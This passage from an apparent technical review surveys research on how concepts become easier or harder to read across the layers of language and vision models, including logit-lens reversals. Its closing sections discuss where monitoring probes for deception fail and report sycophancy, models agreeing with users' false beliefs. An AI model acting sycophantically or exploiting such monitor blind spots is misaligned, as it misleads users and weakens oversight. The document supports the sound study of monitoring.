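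The result counts against the simplest version of the idea, in which the shallow direction points straight at the embeddings of the telltale words. It is weaker evidence against a role for vocabulary in general, because even the earliest layer studied comes after one full step of attention and feed-forward processing, which can re-encode a word's identity along a new direction. A better test would change the vocabulary and keep the meaning, as Nalagatla and colleagues did when they gave their detector harmless requests with violent wording. Henry suggests other designs, such as measuring how much each token contributes or blocking attention between tokens to see which peak disappears.

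### Reading the direction after it has turned

If the direction is still turning at the peak, the peak may be a poor place to measure it. *Geometric Evolution Maps* instead proposes taking the direction from the region's last layer and applying it at the next layer, where, according to the paper, the direction has settled.

Henry compared the two choices by ablation:

1. For every region of a concept, remove the peak direction from the activations at the peak layer.
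2. In a separate run, remove the end-of-region direction at the layer after each region. (The last region has no layer after it, so the final layer serves instead.)
3. Measure how much separation is left at the model's final layer in each run. The better direction is the one whose removal leaves less.

The later direction won in 341 of 493 cases, or 69%. It won for most concepts in 21 of the 29 models.

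But the later direction also has an unfair advantage. The layer after a region is nearly always deeper than the peak, so the model has fewer layers left in which to rebuild the concept before the final measurement. Henry ran a control that replaced each of these layers with another at a similar depth, chosen without regard to where the direction settles. The end-of-region method did better than this control in 263 of 493 cases, or 53.3%, which is indistinguishable from chance. Most of the original gain seems to come from using a deeper layer.

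An earlier version of the control had produced the opposite result, with the method winning 94.5% of the time. But it compared one control layer with all of a concept's end-of-region layers at once, an average of 2.57 per combination, and the control layer was much shallower than most of them. When the number of layers and their depth were matched, nearly all of the advantage disappeared. After leaving out four models with known measurement problems, the method wins 61% of the time, but this remaining advantage is statistically significant in only one of eight reasonable ways of running the analysis.

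The later layer isn't better for classification either. In six models, Henry tested how well a direction sorted held-out texts at the peak and after the region, computing the direction in two ways. On the scale from 0.5 to 1, the average difference between the layers was below 0.006 with both methods, and the confidence intervals included zero. A difference between layers that matters for ablation can therefore fail to show up in classification.

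In *Enter The Concept Allocation Zone (CAZ)*, a May 2026 post announcing the first versions, Henry reported that the later direction did better in 78% of trials on models with ordinary multi-head attention, but in only 47% on models whose attention heads share some of their inputs. With six more models and repeated measurements, the two groups no longer differ significantly. The third paper gives almost the same overall success rate as *Geometric Evolution Maps*, 68.8%, but it uses the same stored runs, so the agreement is not a replication.

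A concept's direction turns between the start and end of a region, but the size of the turn is somewhat uncertain. The average cosine of 0.285 between the two ends depends on how finely the detector divides the layers, because a direction has less room to turn in a narrow region. Henry measured the noise floor of 0.970 by comparing estimates from two halves of the texts at the peaks, where estimates are most reliable, and the floor at the start of a region is probably lower. Neither problem is large enough to explain the whole gap between 0.285 and 0.970. Every model in the set shows substantial turning, with average cosines ranging from 0.10 in GPT-2 small to 0.49 in Qwen2.5-3B.

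### A dip in a reasoning score

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, a study from outside Henry's project, examined toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with 26 layers. The reasoning probe distinguishes questions that need two steps ("The director of Spirited Away also directed which earlier film featuring a young witch?") from questions that need one fact ("In which year was the Eiffel Tower completed?"). The study computed a new direction at each layer from up to 5,000 examples per class. Sample size matters here because Henry found that 250 pairs are too few to estimate concept directions reliably in Gemma-2-2B and that a typical concept would need roughly 900.

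The average score for the two-step questions fell below its layer-0 level between layers 6 and 14 and recovered at layer 15. The study suggests that combining several facts requires deeper processing, which temporarily pushes the activations towards simple recall.

There is a less interesting explanation, which follows from how the score works. With $w_\ell$ as the unit vector from one class average to the other and $m_\ell$ as the midpoint between them, the average score of the positive class is

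$$w_\ell \cdot \bar h_\ell^{\,+} = w_\ell \cdot m_\ell + \tfrac12 \lVert \bar h_\ell^{\,+} - \bar h_\ell^{\,-} \rVert.$$

The first term is an offset that both classes share, so only the second depends on how far apart they are. If the offset falls at layer 6 and rises at layer 15, the score dips, although the two kinds of question may be as easy to tell apart as before. A classifier with its threshold at the midpoint between the classes would not be affected.

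The raw score reveals little about accuracy, and the study warns that the two are different quantities. At layer 15, where the score has recovered, every prompt used in the intervention experiments still had a negative score, averaging −21. Yet that layer's probe, corrected for the spread of the data, classified 88% of held-out questions correctly. The dip at layers 6 to 14 is a real feature of the score curve, but it is therefore not evidence that reasoning became harder to read.

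The same study comes closer than Henry's to following single features through the network. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, a model trained to reproduce the output of the feed-forward parts from a sparse set of features. A feature that appears at layer 5 can contribute directly to the reproduced outputs of layers 6, 7 and beyond, so a persistent signal counts as one feature rather than a new one at every layer. For each prompt, the researchers traced which features contributed to the probe's score and drew them as a graph.

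Some of these features become active inside the dip. Features at layers 10, 12 and 14 were much more common in prompts that the probe began to classify correctly at layer 15, with odds up to 8.8 times as high as in prompts where the probe kept doing badly. So the model is producing useful signals for this distinction while the score is low. It is less clear what those signals represent. One feature, which appeared in the graphs of 71 two-step questions and in none of the recall questions, responds to choices such as "formal or casual". It detects the wording of a comparison, which is common in the two-step dataset, rather than reasoning itself.

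The researchers also measured the overlap between the graphs of neighbouring layers by dividing the number of features they share by the number found in either graph. The overlap was low in the first layers, reached about 0.9 between layers 8 and 12, and stayed there. They take this as a sign that a stable core of features forms early and persists through the network. If so, the underlying features hardly change while the reasoning score dips.

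But the graphs would overlap more with depth even if features only accumulated. The graph for layer 8 can contain features from layers 0 to 8, and the graph for layer 9 can contain those from layers 0 to 9. If every layer contributed equally many features and none dropped out, the overlap would be 9/10 for these two graphs and 2/3 for the graphs for layers 1 and 2. The measured curve looks much like this. It is still evidence against a wholesale replacement of features in the middle of the network, which would push the overlap well below 0.9. The published curves come from one representative prompt per concept, so they can't show how often such a replacement happens on other prompts.

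## What the later layers of vision models keep and discard

Researchers can compare image models that share an architecture but were trained on different tasks. These comparisons mostly support the explanation that concepts fade because later layers keep information that helps with the training objective, while other properties of the image become harder to read from them. In the same network, one property can therefore become steadily easier to read from layer to layer, while another becomes easier and then harder. Most properties that fade don't come back. The clearest examples of properties that do are in models that combine vision with language.

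### Clusters in an image classifier

In 2020, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, followed 90,000 photographs from 300 ImageNet classes through ResNet152, an image classifier with 152 layers. At each layer, they estimated how densely the images lie around each point and looked for separate peaks in this density. Each peak is a cluster, and the method finds it without using labels. The clusters changed with depth:

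- At the input, there were two large clusters, roughly of light and dark images.
- By layer 34, only one cluster remained.
- By layer 97, there were two large clusters again, one mostly of animals and one mostly of artifacts (human-made objects).
- After layer 142, these two broke up into groups such as insects, birds and ships, and then into single classes.

The number of large clusters falls and then recovers. The clusters at layer 97 divide the images by a different property from those at the input, so the recovery isn't the return of a concept.

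Clusters of single classes form abruptly, late in the network. At layer 142, an average of 10% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to its own class, but by the end of the network 72% did. Other classifiers showed the same late jump. By contrast, the accuracy of Alain and Bengio's linear probes improved almost steadily through the layers of ResNet-50, a smaller network of the same family. This suggests that a linear probe can partly identify an image's class long before images of that class cluster together.

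The division into animals and artifacts seems to vanish as the individual classes appear. Doimo and colleagues measured how well clusters matched labels using the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. The ARI for the broad division rose to 0.22 by layer 142 and then fell to 0, while the ARI for the 300 classes rose from 0 to 0.55.

The index would fall to about 0 even if the network kept the broad division perfectly. Let $a$ be the share of image pairs that the clusters put together, $b$ the share that the labels put together, and $s$ the share that both put together. Then

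$$\text{ARI} = \frac{s - ab}{\tfrac12(a+b) - ab}.$$

Suppose the last layer sorted the images perfectly into 300 equal classes, 55% of them artifacts and 45% animals. No cluster would mix artifacts and animals, but $a$ and $s$ would both be 1/300 and $b$ about 0.505, so the index for the broad division would be only 0.007. In the real network, animal clusters and artifact clusters still lie mostly in different regions at the last layer, so the arrangement of the narrower clusters preserves the broad division.

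### Broad categories and individual images

In *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment*, Du, Dai and colleagues (2026) found both a steady rise and a rise followed by a fall across the layers of the same network. They used EEG recordings of ten people looking at photographs. For a given layer of a vision model, they trained an encoder to match each recording with the model's activations for the photograph the person had seen. They then tested the encoder on new recordings by finding each one's best match among 200 photographs.

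In InternViT, a large vision transformer (a transformer that treats patches of an image as tokens), the best match was the right photograph 82.6% of the time at layer 28, about 60% of the way through, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Accuracy was lower at earlier and later layers. For one participant, Du and colleagues also plotted the share of the five best matches that came from the right broad category, such as animals, food or vehicles, and this share rose all the way to the end. When the person had seen an ostrich, the best match at the middle layer was the ostrich, followed by objects with thin legs, such as a crib and a table. At the final output, the matches were mostly other animals, including sheep and pigeons.

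The researchers conclude that the last layers lose visual detail, which is plausible, but their test is indirect. Each of the 200 photographs shows a different kind of object, so a layer that recorded only the exact kind of object could in principle still identify every photograph. Accuracy may instead fall because EEG carries more usable information about shape and texture than about the kind of object. The researchers also compared layers on the test photographs themselves, and they describe this part of the work as exploratory.

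Part of the drop in accuracy at the end may also come from a change in the readout. The standard set-up averaged over all image patches for the middle layers of transformers, but used a single summary token for the final output. This change can't explain the whole pattern, because accuracy in another transformer, ViT-H/14, had already peaked about 32% of the way through the network.

Averaging the patches also exaggerates how much accuracy rises in the first half of the network. At an early layer of InternViT, accuracy was 47.4% with a plain average and 78.1% when a small network learned how much weight to give each patch. Much of the information that seemed to be missing from this layer was there, but only in some of the patches.

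### How the training objective moves the peak

Image GPT, a model from OpenAI, learned to predict the pixels of an image one after another, much as a language model predicts words. In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (2020), Chen, Radford and colleagues trained linear probes on its layers to recognise classes of objects. In the 48-layer version, accuracy rose until about the middle and then fell. The researchers describe the curves as "strongly unimodal", meaning that each has a single peak. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 96.3% with the best layer and 2.4 points lower with the last.

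Chen and colleagues suggest that the first half of Image GPT gathers context into a description of the whole image, and the second half uses it to predict the next pixel. In networks trained to classify images, by contrast, the layer just before the output usually has the best features. Image GPT's later layers can also learn to support classification. When Chen and colleagues retrained the entire network as a classifier, attaching the classification step to the last layer eventually worked better than attaching it to the layer that had the best features before retraining.

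A model that learns from captions can also have its best features for some tasks before the output. In *Perception Encoder* (2025), Bolya, Huang and colleagues trained a vision model at Meta to match images and videos with text. Its output was excellent for classification and retrieval, but the best features for answering questions about images, detecting objects or estimating distance were in intermediate layers, at depths that varied by task. These features rivalled those of models whose training suited the tasks better.

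Bolya and colleagues then trained two further versions of the model. They adapted one version's output to a language model, and trained the other to reproduce the model's own intermediate features at the output, with additional guidance from a segmentation model. Both versions had strong features for their tasks at the output. Where the best features appear therefore depends on training as well as architecture, although the extra training may also have improved the features.

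Captions mostly name things visible in an image, so one would expect a model that learns from captions to bring images of the same thing together near its output. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Capsule Lens* while training a CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions. During training, the largest cosine distance between a concept's examples and their average direction shrank from about 0.61 to 0.28 in the last block, while it grew in blocks 2 to 8. In several trained vision encoders, concepts also overlapped least near the end, although the overlap remained large in most of these models.

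Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *From Colors to Classes*, using four vision transformers with the same 12-layer architecture but different pretraining. They labelled each neuron according to the images that activated it most, and kept the neurons with the clearest labels. Colour neurons dominated the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last, while neurons for objects, plants and animals became more common. A probe might still be able to read colour from the last layer by combining weak signals from many neurons.

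They also scored the visual complexity of the five images that most activated each neuron. The average rose steadily with depth in three of the models. In DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images, it peaked in the middle layers, fell a little and rose again at the last layer. This is a small return in the average complexity of images, rather than in how well a concept can be decoded.

One of the other models, MAE, learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images. Colour did not return in its last layers, unlike in wav2vec 2.0, where the last layers return towards the input. This is probably because MAE has a separate decoder for rebuilding the pixels, so the layers in this study didn't have to return to the input themselves.

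Retraining gives more direct evidence that the task matters. Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned three of the transformers to classify blood cells, for which colour and shape are important. On average, the share of neurons for colours and textures grew, and the share for objects, organisms and activities shrank.

The final layer still seems to be the best for some tasks. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven kinds of vision model could detect images from outside a given set of categories, and most did best at or near the last layer. But the comparison favours that layer, because the researchers applied each model's own final readout to all the earlier layers, as the logit lens does. Even with this readout, combining the last layer with a few earlier ones often worked better than using it alone, particularly in CLIP models, so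 the earlier layers contained useful additional information.

### Segmentation falls and recovers in vision-language models

Many vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, a language model, and an adapter that converts the encoder's vectors into the format of the language model's token embeddings. Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, built three such models, using the language model Vicuna-7B with a different encoder each time. At every stage, they trained a new linear probe to divide photographs into regions of 150 classes, such as wall, bed or sky. For each class, they divided the area shared by the prediction and the correct answer by the area covered by either, and then averaged over the classes:

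| Encoder | Encoder output | After the adapter | Best layer of the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.4% | 33.2% | 40.7% |
| DINOv2 | 45.6% | 42.9% | 44.5% |
| SigLIP | 38.7% | 31.4% | 35.4% |

Linear decodability does fall at the adapter and recover in the language model. Each stage has its own new probe, so a change of direction alone can't explain the pattern. The fall is only 1.2 points with CLIP, and on two other datasets Wu and colleagues describe a consistent fall only for DINOv2 and SigLIP. With those two encoders, decodability doesn't recover to its level at the encoder's output.

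The adapter processes each patch separately, but attention in the language model brings in information from other patches. To test whether this explains the recovery, the researchers chose images in which the probe had mistaken some patches for another class, such as ceiling for sky. When they blocked attention to all patches labelled "sky", the mistakes disappeared in earlier layers than without the blocking. When they instead blocked attention to the patches correctly labelled "ceiling", more mistakes remained, in some cases more than at the start. Correctly labelled patches therefore help correct the others. The researchers blocked attention in all layers at once, so the experiment doesn't show which layers make the corrections.

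Vicuna normally processes the patches row by row, and each patch can attend only to earlier ones. The first patch therefore receives no information from the rest of the image, and the probe classified only 62% of its pixels correctly. In a version trained with attention in both directions between patches, that share rose to 76%.

The same change removed a late decline in the SigLIP model's segmentation performance. With ordinary attention, performance peaked at layer 12 of 32 and then fell. With attention in both directions, it improved up to the last layer and reached 41.3%, better than the encoder's own output. Both versions had the same training data and procedure, so the objective alone doesn't determine whether a property fades in the later layers.

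### Distance perception before and after robot training

Further training can turn a late rise into a late fall. Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026), in *From Recovery to Drop-off*, compared an open vision-language model, Molmo2-ER, with MolmoAct2-LIBERO, a robot controller developed from it. Both have the same 36 layers, so the researchers could compare them layer by layer:

1. They ran both models on 400 camera images from LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks, and recorded the vectors at the image positions.
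2. They used a third model, Depth-Anything-3, to estimate how far each pixel is from the camera, and treated its estimates as the correct answers.
3. For each layer of each model, they trained a new non-linear probe with 41.8 million parameters to predict these distances.
4. They tested the probes on images from robot runs that they had kept out of training.

After adjusting the scale and offset of each predicted image, they counted the share of pixels for which the predicted distance $\hat d$ and the reference distance $d$ satisfy

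$$\max\!\left(\frac{\hat d}{d}, \frac{d}{\hat d}\right) < 1.25.$$

| Layer | Before robot training | After robot training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.712 | 0.636 |
| 5 | 0.710 | 0.652 |
| 8 | 0.663 | 0.566 |
| 11 | 0.699 | 0.523 |
| 20 | 0.684 | 0.644 |
| 28 | 0.712 | 0.629 |
| 35 | 0.752 | 0.506 |

The robot model scored lower at every layer, and the gap was widest at the end. From layer 28 to layer 35, the score rose by 0.040 in the original model and fell by 0.123 in the robot model. The study used only one pair of models and one random seed, but the final gap of 0.246 is much larger than the usual fluctuations between neighbouring layers.

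Hackett and colleagues describe the original model's curve as a drop followed by a recovery. The late rise is clear, but the early drop is doubtful. The low point at layer 8 is narrow, with scores of 0.704 at layer 7 and 0.703 at layer 10, and the averages for layers 0 to 8 and layers 9 to 27 are almost the same, at 0.705 and 0.701. The robot model's recovery is more convincing. Its score falls from 0.652 at layer 5 to 0.523 at layer 11, rises to 0.644 at layer 20, and falls again at the end.

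Information may still be present in the residual stream when probe scores are low. When the researchers probed only the sum of the feed-forward outputs up to a given layer, the original model scored between 0.80 and 0.84 through most of the network, compared with 0.66 to 0.75 for the full stream. They suspect that the large vectors entering the first layer hide the signal. In the robot model, however, the score for the feed-forward sum also fell in the final layers, from about 0.68 to 0.38.

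To find the source of the late fall, the researchers deleted either the attention outputs or the feed-forward outputs of three layers at a time, then trained a new probe on the last layer. Deleting the feed-forward outputs of layers 33 to 35 raised the robot model's final score from 0.506 to 0.584, while deleting the attention outputs of the same layers raised it only to 0.537. In the original model, deleting the feed-forward outputs added only 0.015. Some improvement was to be expected in the robot model, because deleting everything that layers 33 to 35 add would leave the vectors of layer 32, where the score was 0.576. But removing the feed-forward outputs alone was enough to undo the fall in these three layers.

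The comparison shows that further training can make a visual property much harder to read at the end of a network, but it can't separate the effects of the new objective and the new data. The model first learned to predict robot actions as tokens while also training on general image data. A separate action module then learned to produce movements while the main network stayed fixed. Finally, the module and the main network trained together on robot data alone.

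Other kinds of further training change much less. Tang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-VL, another vision-language model, to answer questions about images. Only the last of the five layers they tracked changed noticeably, and the average direction of a concept's images turned by about 13 degrees there.

The robot controller may still have good access to distance. Its action module uses the keys and values that attention computes from each layer's input, so it can draw on the middle layers, where distance is easier to read. It never uses the last layer's output at the image positions, and neither does the original model, which predicts text from the text positions. So neither training objective directly rewards the last layer for keeping distance readable in that output. This may explain why the robot model could lose distance there, but not why distance becomes easier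 to read there in the original model.

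## Middle-layer answers that later layers reverse

In the profiles so far, a concept became harder to read at some layers. In a reversal, a middle layer favours one answer and a later layer favours the opposite one, and both readings can be equally clear. Suppose a question has a right and a wrong answer, each a single token, and the logit lens gives both a score at layer $\ell$. The margin between them is

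$$m(\ell) = \operatorname{logit}_\ell(\text{right}) - \operatorname{logit}_\ell(\text{wrong}).$$

The logit margin between the right and wrong answers shrinks towards zero if the model's preference for the right answer fades, and changes sign if that preference reverses. A new probe trained at each layer may not detect either change, because the right answer can stay decodable even when the wrong one has the higher logit.

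### Copying false examples

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave language models up to 40 labelled texts and then a new text to classify. In some prompts every label was wrong in a consistent way, for instance with "positive" and "negative" swapped. They used the logit lens to read the prediction at each layer of eleven models with up to 20 billion parameters.

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with true and false labels. After a "critical layer", it tended to keep rising with true labels and fell with false ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the two accuracies diverged around layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. With false labels, the full model's accuracy averaged 37.4% over 14 datasets. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised this to 47.7%. Accuracy was 47.6% when only the attention heads in those layers were switched off,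 and 38.0% when only the feed-forward parts were.

Some of these heads attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class and raise the probability of those labels. Removing five of them closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with true labels and prompts with false labels. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) later identified two more groups of heads that help process false examples.

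However, the middle layers' 47.7% is far below the 65.5% that the full model reached with true labels, so they didn't hold a finished correct answer. It is also debatable whether the late change is an error, since 40 consistently swapped labels could amount to an instruction to swap them.

### Pairs of sentences that differ in one word

Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, studied the opposite case, in which the middle layers lean towards the wrong answer and the output is right. The main test uses 278 pairs of sentences. The sentences in a pair differ only in a word that reverses the answer, such as a negation, and share the same two candidate answers. The procedure is as follows:

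1. Run both sentences, $a$ and $b$, through the model, and read the logits of the two candidate answers at every layer with the logit lens.
2. For each sentence, subtract the second candidate's logit from the first's to get the margins $m_a(\ell)$ and $m_b(\ell)$.
3. Subtract one margin from the other, $D(\ell) = m_a(\ell) - m_b(\ell)$. The sign of $D$ at the last layer counts as the model's decision.
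4. Between 25% and 90% of relative depth, find the point where $D$ goes furthest in the opposite direction. Deng calls the size of this excursion the "wrong-dip".

In an imaginary example, a model reads either "The valve is open" or "The valve is not open" and answers "yes" or "no" to whether water can flow. At the last layer, the margins in favour of "yes" are 4 and −3, so $D$ is 7 and the model distinguishes the sentences correctly. At a middle layer, the margins are 1.0 and 1.5, so $D$ is −0.5.

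The subtraction removes any general bias towards one answer, because the bias adds the same amount to both margins. Such biases are common. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that Pythia-6.9B favoured "positive" on average until the last layer when classifying sentiment. Without the subtraction, negative reviews would tend to look like late reversals.

However, a negative $D$ is a weaker finding than the name "wrong-dip" suggests. In the example, the middle layer favours "yes" for both sentences, which is right for the first one, and only the effect of "not" goes in the wrong direction. Taking the largest excursion over many layers also makes random fluctuations appear as small dips, so comparisons between models or items are more informative than absolute values.

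Deng copied the middle-layer state into a neutral prompt and let the remaining layers process it, to check that the dip wasn't just a product of the lens. If the model then favours the wrong token, the state itself must push the output that way. Deng reports this effect in all 12 models of the main series, which are versions of Qwen2.5.

In the original sentence, later layers can still attend to the word "not" at its own position, but the neutral prompt that receives the transplanted state doesn't contain that word. The test therefore shows what output the state produces without the rest of the sentence. A wrong answer may mean that the model hadn't finished combining the words yet, rather than that it had settled on that answer.

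### The effect of instruction tuning

Deng used the transplant test to compare base models with versions trained to follow instructions:

| Model | Change in wrong-dip after instruction tuning | Paired t |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 | 9.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 | 7.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 | 5.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 | 9.37 |
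| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | +0.058 | 3.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 | −2.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 | −1.29 |

Instruction tuning clearly increases the dip in Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters. It slightly reduces the dip in Llama-3-8B, but the p-value is about 0.02, which wouldn't remain significant after correcting for nine comparisons. Every model answered at least 97% of the pairs correctly, so these differences aren't visible in the outputs.

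Deng attributes the differences to the companies' tuning recipes, which is plausible because each comparison starts from the same base model. But the base models also differ in data and architecture, and the same recipe might have a different effect on another base.

### When the logit lens exaggerates a reversal

For Llama-3-8B, the wrong-dip was 0.72 with the logit lens and 0.023 with the transplant test, about thirty times smaller. The lens can also misrank models by the size of their internal reversal. On one set of 142 test items, the Llama base model had a larger dip than the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model with the lens (0.72 against 0.49) but a smaller one with the transplant test (0.05 against 0.13).

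A small effect from a transplant doesn't prove that the inserted state contained little information, because later layers may overwrite or cancel that state, as they do in self-repair.

A tuned lens can hide the dip. The dip shrank when Deng trained the lens on sentences like those in the test, and returned when the training text was general. The lens is trained to match the final output, so it can learn from similar sentences to map a middle-layer state that favors the wrong answer to the right answer.

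Simple programming errors can also distort logit lens results. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the study normalised the final vector twice, because common software returns it already normalised. With this error, the lens's top token at the last layer matched the model's real top token in only 16% to 88% of test cases, depending on the model. After the correction, it matched in 96% to 100%. Anyone using the logit lens can run this check, because the lens should reproduce the model's output at the last layer.

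### Dependence on late correction

If late layers correct a middle-layer lean toward the wrong answer, removing their contribution should cause errors on the items that need correcting. Deng tested this by switching off what the last 15% of layers add to the residual stream. On the 278 pairs, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell only from 98% to 95%. The answer changed for 11% of items in the third with the largest dips and for none in the third with the smallest.

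The contrast was larger for 200 pairs that test role binding (who did what to whom), where answers flipped for 29.3% of high-dip items and 3.4% of low-dip items. Each group is a third of the pairs, at most 67, so this comparison is based on about twenty flips.

Part of the association is built into the test. With the last 15% of layers fully switched off, the output step receives the vector from 85% of the way through the network, which is the same vector the logit lens reads at that depth. If a flip means that $D$ has the opposite sign from the intact model's decision, then every item that flips had a wrong-way $D$ at 85%, inside the window where Deng looks for dips. The experiment shows how many answers depend on the last layers, but it is weak independent evidence that dips predict failures.

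Compressing the weights is a better test. Deng replaced the weight matrices in late feed-forward parts with low-rank approximations, which keep only their strongest directions. In the Qwen2.5-0.5B base model, high-dip items flipped up to 3.7 times as often as low-dip items. Quantizing the whole network, which stored each weight with 8 bits, also caused flips, but these were unrelated to the dip, and the size of the final margin predicted them better. This helps rule out that high-dip items are merely close calls, since close calls should also flip first under quantization.

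The evidence links dips to structural damage in general more firmly than to late correction in particular. In the smaller Qwen models, dips did not predict flips after low-rank compression of the middle layers. But in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, dips did predict flips after the removal of half the feed-forward channels in the middle layers.

The link between the dip and flipped answers also holds in more natural text. On 96 short stories, Deng had Qwen-7B choose between answers by comparing the probabilities of whole phrases. Compressing the late layers flipped 46% of high-dip items and 8% of low-dip items. When the model wrote out its answers instead, the same kinds of damage changed up to 100% of them, regardless of the dip. Failures in written answers can therefore come from the answering step and be poor evidence of the model's earlier preference.

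Fine-tuning changes the dip without changing the visible accuracy. Deng fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B in two ways, either on the right answers alone or with an added penalty for wrong-way margins in the middle layers. On 240 new items, the results were:

| Version | Accuracy | Wrong-dip (transplant) | Accuracy after compressing middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 96.7% | 0.230 | 69.6% |
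| Right answers alone | 100% | 0.378 | 87.2% |
| With the penalty | 99.6% | 0.068 | 94.3% |

The penalty helped in all three training runs, and significantly in two. But training on the right answers alone made the dip larger and the model more robust, so a large dip does not necessarily mean that a model will handle compression badly.

### Correct visual answers that lose to text

Vision-language models can move from right to wrong. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, showed models a picture together with a false text, such as a red car and the statement that the car is blue, and asked about the picture. To exclude plain errors of vision, they analysed only questions that a model had answered correctly five times out of five with a true text. At each layer, they used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the two answers:

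$$\text{MDR}(\ell) = \log\frac{P_\ell(\text{answer from the picture})}{P_\ell(\text{answer from the text})}.$$

When LLaVA-1.6-7B wrongly followed the text, the average ratio was positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the late ones. Li and colleagues also located the layer where predictions changed most abruptly. At that layer, 85% of the failures shifted towards the text, while 89% of the successes shifted towards the picture or held steady.

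These two percentages are less informative than they seem, because a failure is defined as a case where the text's answer wins at the end. Any earlier lean towards the picture, or even a tie, therefore produces a shift towards the text. The main finding is the earlier lean, but it relies on the lens that exaggerated the dip in Llama-3-8B.

Li and colleagues also tried to restore the middle-layer answer by mixing the logits from the layer with the abrupt change into the final logits. They gave the earlier logits more weight when a confident prediction had lost most of its probability by the final layer. With ordinary decoding, this raised accuracy on their conflict questions in all five models tested, including from 42.4% to 49.5% in LLaVA-1.6 and from 75.6% to 77.4% in Qwen3-VL. The middle layers therefore held a usable visual answer in some of the cases where the final answer was wrong,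 though about half of LLaVA-1.6's answers were still wrong after the change.

Li and colleagues describe this as late layers overriding a correct answer. Another possibility is that the correct answer was readable but never had much influence on the output. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, found evidence for this using edited pictures, such as an ostrich with three legs. Asked to count the legs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B usually still answered "two". In half of these failures, a non-linear probe at some middle layer gave the correct count a probability above 50%, and the share was 62.5% in the 7-billion-parameter version.

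They then ran the 3-billion-parameter model on the unedited picture and replaced the state at the last token with the one from the edited picture, one layer at a time. Replacing it at the last layer moved the margin towards the edited count by 0.301, which is the full difference between the two runs. Replacing it at layer 26 of 36 moved the margin by only 0.067, and at layer 27 by 0.223. Nearly all of the increase between these two layers came from the attention step of layer 27, which brings in information from other positions. Before layer 27, the count in the last token's state had little effect on the answer, even where a probe could read it.

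Factual questions show a similar delay. *The Shape of Wisdom* took questions that a model answered wrongly and moved the model's internal state to the average state for the right answer. This corrected at most 1% of errors when done before the layer where answers become readable, and 83% to 97% when done at 90% of the model's depth.

Within the same model, later layers can correct some wrong middle-layer answers and overturn some right ones. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked two video-language models to choose between a true description of a video and a slightly altered one. For questions about places and causes, the middle layers favoured neither description or favoured the false one, and the true one led from about layer 22. When the models failed on questions about the order of events, the true description had led until the late layers. Wording explains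 some of these failures. When the true description contained "while", the models chose it in only 13% and 17% of cases, even when given the video.

### Consequences for monitoring

A monitor that reads a middle layer can be wrong about the model's final answer in either direction. On Deng's pairs, it would report a lean toward the wrong answer in models that almost always answer correctly. On the picture conflicts, it could report the right answer shortly before the model gives the wrong one.

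A monitor that looks only for reversals would miss other failures. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. When the prompt stated a false belief, seven open models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens showed the user's answer taking over around layer 19 of 32. But with the false belief in the prompt, the correct answer had no strong lead at any layer, so there was no clear reversal to detect.

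Some errors form much earlier. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examined 73 sound clips that a model identified correctly from the audio but incorrectly from its own written description. In 59% of these cases, the wrong answer had taken over within the first 20% of the layers. Other errors form very late. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traced wrong counts to single feed-forward blocks at 85% to 93% of the network's depth. In one model, removing a late block changed the incorrect count but never produced the correct one.

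It can also be unclear whether a middle layer held the right answer in a particular failure. Ruscio and Thompson asked eight open models factual questions and looked for the first token of the right answer in the middle layers. The logit lens found it in 23% to 42% of the failures, and a trained probe in 27% to 31%, compared with 10% to 15% for a control probe trained on random labels. But the logit lens, a tuned lens and the trained probe all agreed in only 10% to 16% of the failures. They therefore warn against treating such a reading as the model's belief.

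Compression creates a separate risk because a developer may test the original model and then release a pruned one. If some correct or safe answers depend on components that pruning weakens, the original test results don't apply to the pruned model. Deng recommends measuring the dip before pruning or low-rank compression, and the final margin before quantization. Large dips don't always lead to failure, so these measurements are most useful for choosing prompts that the developer still has to test on the compressed model.

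## Choosing the layer at which to read safety-relevant features

Anyone who wants to monitor a model for deception or harmful requests has to decide which activations the probe should read. The usual approach, which Henry calls the "best layer" heuristic, goes like this:

1. Collect labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and split them into training, validation and test sets.
2. Train a probe at every layer on the training set.
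3. Keep the layer whose probe scores highest on the validation set.
4. Set an alarm threshold, and measure the chosen probe on the test set.

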